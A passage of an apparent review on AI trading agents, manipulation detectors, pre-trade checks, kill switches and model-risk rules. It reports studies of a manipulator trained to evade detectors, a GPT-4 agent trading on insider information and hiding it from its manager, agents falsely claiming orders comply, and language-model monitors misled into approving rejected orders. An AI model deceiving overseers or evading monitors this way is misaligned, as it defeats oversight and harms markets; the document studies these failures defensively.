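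The experiment cannot settle this, because it used the same detector to guide the agents and to evaluate them. Byrd openly equates spoofing with a high detector score and acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises. The recommended remedy is to use several detectors. It would have been better to evaluate the agents with a detector built from different examples and not used in training, or to measure directly how their bids affected prices.

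### Training against an adaptive manipulator

Wang and Wellman had made that kind of measurement earlier, in 2020. In *Market Manipulation*, they wrote a manipulator by hand for a simulated market and trained a detector to distinguish its orders from a market maker's. They then trained another model to disguise the manipulator's orders as market making while changing them as little as possible. They trained a new detector on the disguised orders and continued the cycle for three rounds.

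Each disguise got past the existing detector more than 99% of the time, but each retrained detector caught it. A detector that never changes offers little protection against an opponent that can practise on it. Byrd's guided agents had a milder version of this opportunity, since a fixed detector's score affected everything they learned or chose. Retraining the detector would help, but a detector that helps to train an agent can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

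Wang and Wellman measured harm by feeding each disguised set of orders back into the simulated market and comparing prices with those in a matching run without false orders. By the third round, hiding from the detectors had reduced the manipulator's effect on prices to about a fifth of the original manipulator's. The manipulator earned no more than a trader who followed the same rules for buying and selling but placed no false orders.

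That is the most encouraging result in this line of work, though it may depend on a weak opponent. Training rewarded the rewriting model for fooling the detector and staying close to the original orders, but not directly for moving prices or making money. Wang and Wellman caution that a better disguise might keep more of the manipulation's effect. They also explain that both experiments use artificial spoofing because few real order records have been identified as manipulation.

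An agent can also manipulate a market without using orders. Ren and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning trader that controlled a language model posting on a simulated social feed. The trader learned to manipulate another trader that followed sentiment on the feed, and its own profit rose by about half. A detector that monitors only orders and cancellations would miss the posts.

### The insider-trading test

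Reward-based correction can carry over to some language-model agents. Ren and colleagues list several that developers tune on trading results, including Alpha-R1, which learns from realised portfolio returns. A developer could reduce such a reward according to a detector's score, as Byrd did. But a firm that rents a finished model usually cannot retrain it, so it can only write instructions, test the model's behaviour and add checks outside the model.

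In the best-known test of this kind, from 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play Alpha, an automated portfolio manager under pressure to perform at an invented company. A coworker gave Alpha a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 usually traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager, although the prompt did not tell it to lie. How often it made the trade depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, which ranged from permissive to strongly discouraging. According to Ren and colleagues, the strictest instruction against illegal trading brought the rate close to zero, but not to zero.

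GPT-4 is long out of date, so the rates are now only of historical interest, but what the test measured is still disputed. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the prompt supplied the character, the goal and the pressure, so the model may have been continuing a story about a dishonest trader. The test also sampled each reply at random from the model's probabilities, so a lie in the transcript could be an answer to which the model gave a lower probability than the truth.

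Shkolnikov reran the reporting half of the scenario on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In this half, Alpha has already traded on the tip, and someone asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer over the true one, rather than sampling replies.

Both models favoured concealment more when the manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, so the chance of actually misleading someone affected their answers. The effect depended heavily on phrasing. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively.

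Another comparison separated the effect of having a motive to deceive from the effect of being told how to do it. One prompt gave Alpha a reason to hide the source, because admitting to it would reverse the trade and forfeit the gains. The other also told Alpha to present the trade as the result of public analysis. That instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may respond differently.

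A false report is a problem for a compliance officer whether or not the model has a deceptive goal of its own. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If random sampling produces the false answer, stricter sampling can help. In a separate test with simple factual questions, about one in five sampled answers was false when the sampling rule allowed a false answer, and none were false when it didn't. If the phrasing of the prompt produces the false answer, a firm should test many phrasings, because passing with one is weak evidence that the model will pass with another.

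Ren and colleagues report that a model's visible reasoning also differed from its internal reasoning in one test during Alpha Arena, a trading contest with real money.

### ReguSim: what agents attempt

In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intent by separately recording the reasons an agent gives, the order it attempts, whether an order check blocks that order, and what evidence a monitor receives. They released the simulation in August 2026 and ran newer models on it in late September and early October.

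A session starts with $100,000 and lasts ten simulated days, with three decisions a day. Prices follow a preset path, with a 15% jump on day 4 and a 15% fall on day 7 to test limits on daily price moves. Orders fill in full at the current price and never affect it, so no agent could have profited from spoofing. The five sets of rules are simplified versions of those in the US, mainland Chinese and Hong Kong markets, plus one lax and one strict invented set. The mainland version blocks sales of shares bought the same day and trades at prices more than 10% from the previous close. Each prompt gives the rules, one of three goals and either a cautious or an aggressive personality.

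| Model | Orders rejected | Decisions that led to a trade | Sessions without any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 8.9% | 15.6% | 42.5% |
| **Claude Fable** | 11.5% | 38.0% | 10.7% |
| **Kimi K3** | 18.9% | 26.2% | 17.2% |

A fourth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, completed too few sessions for an overall estimate.

Astra has the lowest rejection rate, but a session without orders counts as zero rejections, and Astra placed no orders in more than 40% of its sessions. In sessions with at least one order, the average rejection rate is about 15% for Astra, 13% for Claude Fable and 23% for Kimi, so Claude Fable has the lowest. An agent that rarely trades will rarely break a rule, so a low violation rate reported by a developer may partly reflect inactivity.

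Most rejected orders broke market rules, including practically all of Claude Fable's. More than a third of Kimi's were rejected for other reasons, such as too little cash or too few shares. The standard prompt left out some facts that the order check used, including how many shares the agent had bought that day. Supplying them barely changed the rates for Astra and Claude Fable, so missing information probably does not explain most of the failures, though this comparison was too small to give a margin of error.

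Incentives mattered more. Astra's rejection rate was 14.6% with an aggressive personality and 3.2% with a cautious one, while Kimi's was 28.8% and 9.0%. Agents told to care only about maximum profit also had more rejections than agents asked to stay within the rules. Telling agents to avoid detection had no consistent effect. The groups faced different price paths, so these differences suggest a causal effect but don't prove one.

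An example from the older DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why Luo and colleagues separate the stated reasons from the order. In the Chinese setting, the model noted that the share had risen 15.4%, well beyond the 10% limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and added, "The order complies with all regulatory constraints." The order check rejected the sale.

The agents could not learn from such rejections, because every decision began with a fresh prompt and no record of earlier messages. ReguSim therefore measures how agents behave without safety feedback. Extra instructions may not make up for the missing feedback. In a trading simulation in *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a one-sentence reminder about conduct lowered one model's alert rate but led another to complete fewer trades without any detectable benefit.

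### ReguSim: language models as monitors

Kurshan and colleagues would let AI agents do some of the monitoring, and Luo and colleagues tested the same four models as monitors. They generated 900 marked records from 225 artificial scenarios. Half belonged to a manipulation, either spoofing, wash trading (here, one trader's matching purchases and sales), pump-and-dump, churning (heavy trading with no economic purpose) or marking the close (large trades timed for the end of a period). The monitor received a marked record with up to four neighbours on each side and had to decide whether the marked record was part of a manipulation.

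The measure is F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alerts that are correct). Kimi scored 70.9%, Claude Fable 70.0%, DeepSeek Flash 62.4% and Astra 60.6%. A set of hand-written rules also scored 70.0%. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, scored 89.2% using 17 numbers calculated from the same records.

The last comparison is somewhat unfair, because the classifier had learned from 900 labelled examples and the language models had received none. The classifier scored 100% on spoofing, but like the near-perfect detector in Byrd's experiment, it had trained on data from the same generator that produced the test. Neither result shows how well such a detector would recognise a spoofer that someone else had designed.

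In a test where half of the records were manipulative, Kimi caught 91.7% of the manipulative ones, but about four in ten of its alerts were wrong. Manipulation is much rarer in a real market, so false alerts would make up a far larger share of its alerts there.

The models also relied on clues that a real monitor would not have. On identical trades, F1 was 8 to 18 percentage points higher when account names hinted at the accounts' roles than when the names were neutral codes. Rewording and reordering the prompt also changed the results, in one case lowering Claude Fable's F1 by 8 points.

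In a final test, the models acted as monitors and judged whether 256 orders attempted by DeepSeek V4 Pro should go through. The order check had rejected half of them. Given only the rules, the account and the order, Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 rejected orders. When it also received the trader's reasons, it approved 19. Adding an instruction to check the order against cash, holdings and limits, and to test each of the trader's claims, reduced this to 2. Claude Fable did not block any acceptable order in any of these versions.

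Neither the trader's reasons nor the checking instruction clearly changed how the other three models behaved, so the remedy may be specific to Claude Fable. In another version, the monitors received the order check's verdict along with the trader's reasons. Three of them then approved almost none of the orders the check had rejected, but DeepSeek Flash still approved 14%. All the wrongly approved orders had failed on cash, holdings or borrowing limits, which ordinary code can check exactly.

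## The firm's order checks and kill switches

Trading firms check orders with ordinary code that runs between the trading agent and the market, so a persuasive explanation from the agent doesn't affect whether an order passes.

The law makes such checks compulsory. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or connect customers to one. In the EU, investment firms that trade by algorithm must follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. The UK kept the same standards after leaving the EU. Both sets of rules list the checks a firm needs but let the firm set the numerical limits.

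### Who controls the limits

A limit does little good if the trader can raise it. The Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires the broker to keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund that connects its agent to an exchange through a broker may run its own checks, but its orders must still pass the broker's checks, which the fund cannot change.

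The broker must apply the checks before the trade. According to *Market Access*, a page from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, this requirement effectively ended "naked" access, in which customers used a broker's exchange connection without going through its controls. Brokers can use software from an outside supplier if they keep exclusive control of it and do their own due diligence on the supplier, according to SEC staff guidance reported by the National Law Review.

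The rule has a narrow exception that lets a broker hand over specific regulatory checks, but not financial ones, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and has better information about the ultimate client. The original broker remains responsible. Its chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply.

RTS 6 similarly requires a firm that gives clients direct access to a market to run its own checks on their orders, separate from the clients' checks. Only the firm may set the limits. Inside the firm, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it, and so must a risk team that does not report to that trader.

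### From permission to message limits

**Permission to trade.** The software first checks whether the sender may trade at all and whether it may trade this product. The US rule limits market access to people and accounts that the broker has approved in advance. RTS 6 requires firms to block orders from traders who lack permission for a particular instrument. If a firm lets an agent trade only large US shares, this check should block its order for an oil future.

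**Price and size.** A 5% price collar on a share trading at $10.00 would block a bid at $10.60. RTS 6 also requires a maximum value and quantity for each order. The US rule requires brokers to reject orders that exceed price or size limits, either individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

Sometimes a firm wants to send an order that its checks have blocked. RTS 6 allows this in exceptional cases, for one specific trade, if the risk team verifies it and a designated person authorises it. An AI agent that could grant its own exceptions could bypass the checks meant to limit it.

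**Positions and losses.** The US rule requires brokers to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold. The calculation needs to include open orders. Suppose an agent may hold 5,000 shares, already has 3,000, and has open bids for another 1,500. A new order for 1,000 would pass a check that counts only completed trades, but the agent would hold 5,500 shares if every order filled. RTS 6 requires firms to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it. Neither set of rules sets a maximum daily loss, though some firms automatically shut down a strategy that loses too much.

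**Message rates.** A program can stay within every limit on price and size and still flood an exchange with messages. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to cap the number of new orders, changes and cancellations. Firms must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself, after which the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on. The US rule has no separate message limit.

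A message limit can interfere with the kill switch if it also blocks cancellations, because a faulty agent's orders would stay in the market once the agent had used up its allowance. In the TradeGauntlet simulator, Nandi and colleagues avoid this by always letting cancellations through, even when an account's high cancellation rate prevents it from placing new orders.

### Live monitoring and the kill switch

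Orders that are acceptable individually can still cause problems together, so people also have to monitor the agent. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds of an event, and staff whom exchanges and regulators can reach at any time. The US rule requires brokers to send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

Surveillance for manipulation can be slower. RTS 6 requires alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that next day if the process is partly manual. In the five-step spoofing example, the agent would have cancelled its false bids and taken its profit long before an alert was due.

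RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill switch that, in an emergency, can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one agent and leave the others running. Compliance staff must have access to the switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does. The text of the US rule does not mention a kill switch.

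When a firm cancels a faulty program's orders, it must also stop the program from sending more, because the program can replace them within milliseconds. RTS 6 covers this in separate provisions on shutting algorithms down. A kill switch also does not undo completed trades. If an agent has bought 1,000 shares, the firm still owns them and can lose money if their price falls. RTS 6 requires firms to plan for managing these leftover positions and to be able to shut down without disrupting the market, which is harder if many firms use their kill switches at once.

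### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One morning in 2012, a fault in its order software led to losses of more than $460 million. The software was an ordinary fixed-rule program, but order checks are supposed to work whatever the cause of a bad order. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the sequence of events.

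Knight's router, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for different exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer received the count of completed trades.

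In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

The average trade was about 100 shares, so a size limit on single orders would probably have rejected very few. Knight needed a check on the combined size of its orders, and several of its controls might have provided one.

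| Control | What Knight had | Why the orders continued |
|---|---|---|
| **Price limit** | A cap 9.5% away from the best market price | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 did |
| **Position limit** | A $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions collected | Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order |
| **Firm-wide capital limit** | No automatic version | Nothing stopped new orders as the firm's exposure grew |
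| **Check on the router's output** | None | Knight's checks came before the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving it with those entering |
| **Live monitoring** | A screen showing positions after each trade | It gave no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when volume was high |
| **Emergency procedure** | None | Staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading |

An automatic block at the $2 million limit would have acted almost at once, because Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. An alert to a human would have been much less effective. The router would have made about 7,400 trades in the five seconds that RTS 6 now allows for an alert, and someone would still have had to read the alert and decide what to do.

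Knight also had a warning before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

While trying to fix the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so incoming orders started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The case for disconnecting first and diagnosing later is even stronger for a trading agent, because a learned strategy may not contain a line of code that explains the fault.

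Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

### What supervisors have found since

Knight had reviewed its controls before the failure and concluded that they satisfied the rule. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a direct warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to produce live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not broadly review whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

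More recent reviews are more encouraging about the checks themselves. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that failed a check could not leave the firm.

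The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff had a poor understanding of how they worked. Some firms had not invested enough in surveillance for market abuse, and in some cases a few employees had to investigate many alerts. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator required attestations from two of the firms to make sure they made progress.

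The FCA worked from firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. These can show whether a firm has a control and whether someone is responsible for it, but they are weaker evidence of how the control would perform in an incident like Knight Capital's.

The EU's findings were less favourable. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, began reviewing pre-trade controls with national authorities after the flash crash of May 2022, which followed a trading error at Citigroup (ESMA, 2024). *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but their practices often diverged and were not always robust.

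In February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors that covers pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, and touches on AI. The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS, in its summary *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

### Order checks on two Claude models

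Nandi and colleagues tested how a language-model agent behaves when its orders have to pass a firm's checks, which none of these reviews did. They used TradeGauntlet, a simulated market with an order book, and ran 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, and the model made a decision every minute. Its task was either to buy 40 lots (units of trading) cheaply or to act as a market maker while holding no more than 30 lots. Some prompts added a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Unlike the agents in ReguSim, the models received the reason for each failed order and could use it in the next decision.

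Every session had a limit on the account's worst-case position. Beyond that, Nandi and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- **No further check.**
- **A per-order check**, which rejected an order if it was more than twice the quantity usually available at the best prices, if it would occupy a third price level on one side of the book, or if it would cause a self-match, a trade in which the same account is both buyer and seller.
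- **A stricter check**, which did all of this and also capped the total quantity of the account's open orders on each side, because several small orders can add up to a very large one.

Sonnet ran in only two setups, one with no further check and one with the stricter check. Separate detectors examined the orders that reached the market and raised conduct alerts for self-matches and several patterns that resemble spoofing.

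Neither model triggered a conduct alert when its task was to buy. In market making, every conduct alert was a self-match, in which a new order traded against a quote that the model had left in the book. This can happen through carelessness, as when an agent still has an offer to sell at $10.02 and places a new bid at $10.03, which may lead it to buy from itself.

The table shows the market-making sessions. "Fills" is the average number of lots that the model both bought and sold, since a market maker is supposed to do both.

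| Model and prompt | Alerts, no further check | Alerts, stricter check | Fills, no further check | Fills, stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet, task only** | 10 of 30 sessions | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| **Sonnet, with reminder** | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| **Haiku, task only** | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| **Haiku, with reminder** | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

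The per-order check also eliminated Haiku's alerts. The stricter check reduced Sonnet's fills by 3.2 lots a session, or about 15% (95% interval: 1.9 to 4.3 lots). It did not reduce Haiku's fills in market making, but when Haiku's task was to buy, the cap on total quantity lowered the share of the order Haiku completed by about 5 percentage points.

Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 failed because they would have occupied too many price levels, 16 because they would have caused a self-match, and only 9 because of the cap on total quantity. The cap was therefore probably not the main cause of Sonnet's lost trades, and a firm that looked only at the cap might relax the wrong limit.

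Nandi and colleagues also tested the checks on scripted traders with legitimate strategies. Combining the cap with a block on new orders from accounts that cancelled too many old ones reduced a large market maker's volume by about 9%. The cap alone did not reduce its volume when set at twice the usual quantity at the best prices, but halving the cap stopped almost all of its trading. A more patient market maker lost 31% of its volume under the looser cap with no detectable change in profit, so lost volume can also overstate the harm.

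These results come from two models by one developer, in a market with one stock and one account under test. About 7% of Haiku's sessions and 8% of Sonnet's were incomplete because the software could not read a reply from the model. The experiment also provides little evidence about models that try to manipulate the market. When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy, it refused in all 240 rounds.

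### Why zero alerts prove little

Sonnet's alerts fell to zero under the stricter check, although Sonnet still attempted 16 self-matches. The check rejected them all before they could become trades. Because the self-match detector examines only completed trades, it would have raised no alerts however many self-matches Sonnet attempted.

The same thing can happen with limits on quantity. Suppose 10 lots are usually available at the best price. The stricter check caps an account's open orders on one side at 20 lots, and one of the detectors raises an alert only when a suspicious group of orders totals at least 30. If every order has passed the check, the group can never reach 30 lots.

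Nandi and colleagues prove this for changing market conditions. Let $d_i$ be the usual quantity at the best prices when the agent submits order $i$, and let order $j$ be the last in the group. The check allows a total of at most $m$ times $d_j$, and the detector needs at least $k$ times the largest $d_i$ in the group. Orders already in the book can only shrink, through trades or cancellations, so the group's total $T$ always satisfies

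$$T \le m\,d_j \le m \max_i d_i < k \max_i d_i$$

whenever $m$ is smaller than $k$. In the experiment $m$ was 2 and $k$ was 3. Zero alerts of this kind were therefore certain before trading began, whatever the agent did and however bad the detector was.

The check was still useful because it kept the harmful order from reaching the market. But a firm cannot cite the absence of alerts as evidence that its agent behaves well or that its detector works. It needs a record of attempted orders and the reasons for each rejection to assess the agent, and test cases that have not gone through the check to assess the detector. Rejections also give developers safety feedback, since an agent that keeps attempting the same forbidden trade needs fixing even if no rule was broken in the market.

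Because the written rules missed some harmful patterns in the simulation, Nandi and colleagues also tested a learned detector, a logistic regression that uses seven measurements of a session's orders. It caught every harmful session in the test, but they had trained it on strategies of the same kind. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of the large legitimate market maker, which replaces its quotes often, but none of the 400 sessions of the other legitimate traders. A kill switch triggered by this detector would stop a legitimate market maker like this one in about one session in seven. An alert that a person reviews would do less damage, but the FCA found that some firms already struggle with the number of alerts they receive.

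### Authorisation outside the model

A firm could also write its limits into the agent's prompt, or let the software that manages the agent check each proposal. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a broad consensus against letting a model authorise its own actions: the final decision should come from ordinary code outside it. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, work out how this could apply to financial agents. Their design works in four steps:

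1. The agent submits a structured proposal that specifies the action, asset, amount, recipient and market or payment route.
2. A separate program checks the agent's registered identity, its mandate, the limits, the current policy and any human approval the action needs. The agent's reasons carry no weight.
3. If the proposal passes, the program issues a signed token that expires soon, works once, and matches only that exact proposal.
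4. The software connected to the market verifies the token before it carries out the action.

In the last step, the software checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, matches a digital fingerprint of the proposal, and has an unused serial number. If an agent has a token to buy 1,000 shares and the order changes to 10,000, the fingerprint no longer matches. If the agent sends the original order twice, the second attempt fails because the first already used the serial number.

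Gong and colleagues compared this separated design with an agent that could act directly and with one whose managing software first checked common policy rules. They tested each design with 36 unauthorised requests, nine kinds in each of four areas of finance. The direct agent's design accepted all 36, the one with software checks accepted 20, and the separated design accepted none. All three accepted the 8 valid requests.

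The prompted design blocked requests with excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates or missing approvals. It did not check requests again just before execution, and it accepted requests that relied on an outdated policy or injected instructions, requests whose recipient or route changed after the first check, and repeats of requests that had already gone through.

Gong and colleagues used fixed cases and coded stand-ins for the agents instead of a live language model. Their results therefore follow from which checks each design contained and do not measure how often real agents break rules. Nobody tried to steal the signing keys or break into the control program. The test also did not measure delay, which matters a great deal for a fast trader.

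The experiment does illustrate why the position of a check matters. Knight's checks came before the router, which produced millions of orders that no check had approved. A final check after the router, subtracting each trade from the customer's original order, would have tracked how much of the order was left to fill, which Power Peg no longer did.

Such a check can establish that an order is within the agent's authority, but not that it is a good idea or part of an honest strategy. Gong and colleagues leave surveillance for market abuse to independent monitoring, because it often depends on statistics and on what happens after the order. Ren and colleagues note that someone can corrupt an agent's stored beliefs without triggering its risk controls. In their example of the falsified Nvidia headline, the order for another 1,000 shares was within the agent's mandate and had human approval,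 so it could have received a valid token.

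## Validation, change control and records inside the firm

Order checks can reject a model's bad orders, but firms use model risk management to decide whether the model should be running at all. A review can take weeks and produces a report that leads the firm to approve, restrict, rebuild or withdraw the model.

### From risk rating to audit

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is the covering letter, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes the process.

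Suppose a bank builds a model to forecast trading volume, and an execution program will use the forecasts to split clients' large orders. The bank first rates the model's materiality, which depends on how much business relies on the output and what the bank uses it for. If the forecast supports a few trades a week, the bank may just list the model in its inventory and watch for heavier use. If it affects every client order, the bank should examine the model far more thoroughly, especially if it is complex or relies on many assumptions.

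Staff who did not build the model validate it. They check whether its design makes sense and compare its forecasts with actual outcomes, often by running it on past data (a backtest). The guidance calls a review "effective challenge" when the reviewers have the expertise to find a problem, the independence to report it and the standing to get it fixed. Validation normally comes before first use, but if the business can't wait, the bank can launch the model early with tighter limits or closer monitoring.

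After approval, the bank monitors the model's performance. It may send the model back for more work if forecasts miss by more than the bank's thresholds, clients or market conditions change, the model is changed, or the bank plans to use it for something new. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but under SR 26-2 the frequency depends on the model.

Firms usually divide this work among three lines of defence. The first line is the developers and traders, who build and use the model and are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk, validation and compliance staff, who are independent of the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two did their jobs and generally does not repeat the model validation. Ren and colleagues assign development and backtesting to the first line, validation and stress testing to the second, and incident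 reviews to the third, with monitoring shared.

All of this assumes that the model in use is the one that the second line approved.

### Two Sigma's altered models

Two Sigma is a hedge fund manager with more than $60 billion under management. In September 2025 the SEC charged Jian Wu, a former model developer at the firm, with secretly changing at least fourteen investment models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, although his changes had made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. Wu allegedly earned millions of dollars in incentive pay as a result.

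A copied forecast does damage because the firm counts it twice. For example, a fund might average the forecasts of five models, each with a weight of 20% and with independent errors of equal variance. If one model starts to copy another, a single forecast has a weight of 40%. The variance of the average's error rises from 0.20 to 0.28 times that of a single model, a 40% increase, although the fund still appears to have five models.

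The SEC says Two Sigma traded securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended. Some clients lost at least $165 million, which the firm repaid. Order checks would probably have done little to prevent this, since a portfolio can be wrong even if no single order is too large or badly priced.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025), the SEC alleged in January 2025 that Two Sigma employees had noticed vulnerabilities in the firm's investment models four years before it addressed them. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also settled a claim that it had broken a whistleblower protection rule. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

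Wu also faced criminal charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) adds that, after the firm discovered the scheme, Wu allegedly made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports that prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges, so no court had tested their account at that point.

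Change control is meant to prevent unapproved edits to live models. A firm can block developers from editing a live model. It can also store a digital fingerprint of the approved code and parameters and compare it every day with the fingerprint of the running version, since any edit changes the fingerprint. The firm can monitor outputs too, and should investigate if two models that are supposed to be independent start to agree almost perfectly.

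The fingerprint works well for a model that should not change. A trading agent that retrains every night would fail the comparison each time, and the firm would have to decide which changes matter.

### Which rules cover an AI model

The rules on validation differ most over the newest kinds of model.

| Rulebook | Firms | Status | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SR 26-2** | US banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Guidance since April 2026; not enforceable | Covers other machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI |
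| **SS1/23** | UK banks with approval to calculate capital using their own models | Supervisory expectations since May 2024 | Covers AI models |
| **E-23** | Canadian banks and insurers under federal supervision | Supervisory expectations from May 2027 | Covers AI and machine-learning models |
| **RTS 6** | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm | Binding law since January 2018 | Covers trading algorithms of any kind |

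The American guidance, SR 26-2, excludes these models in a footnote on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even without the footnote, its definition of a model would have caused trouble, because it covers only methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. SS1/23, from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, also allows qualitative outputs, so a language model's written recommendation to buy a share fits its definition more easily.

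RTS 6 is the only one of the four that is law, and the only one written for trading. It requires a firm to test an algorithm before deployment and before any substantial update. Each year, the firm must validate its algorithms and trading systems, and its risk staff must write a report for internal audit to review. Many US trading firms have no equivalent, because hedge funds and firms that trade their own money are not banks and SR 26-2 does not apply to them.

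Even at a bank, the exclusion can apply to only part of a system. In FMSB's example of the currency dealer, SR 26-2 covers the forecasting models but not the language model that reads the news. The reinforcement-learning component could be in or out of scope, because the guidance does not define "agentic". The guidance advises banks to consider how models interact, but here one of the interacting models is out of scope.

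FMSB argued in February 2026 that existing guidance was technology-neutral and could already accommodate AI, but that argument became much weaker in the United States two months later.

### What a US bank must rely on

The footnote that excludes AI agents from the guidance also says that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance omits. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that agents remain under the general expectations that apply to all of a bank's activities. Supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice.

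When the guidance came out, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI. The request was still at the planning stage in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Meanwhile, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers had to sort out many of the problems of agentic AI themselves.

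SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI systems. The OCC filled part of that gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that deals mainly with these systems and covers market activities. The title is the US government's new name for AI, which comes from an executive order.

The most useful idea in OCC (2026) is to rate a system by what it can do and how bad a failure would be, instead of by how advanced it is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. A language model that sends its own trading orders would therefore be rated riskier than the same model writing research notes. This fits Gong's distinction between a recommendation and an order, since the rating depends on how many checks separate the two.

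Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may adapt validation to how fast a system changes, how much its outputs vary and whether a supplier keeps updating it. The framework identifies the right problems but sets no standards and creates no new expectations for banks. A bank can use it to prepare for questions an examiner may ask, but will not find in it the standard its answers must meet.

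Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for state examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though the largest trading banks are mostly national banks supervised by the OCC.

### How an agent changes after approval

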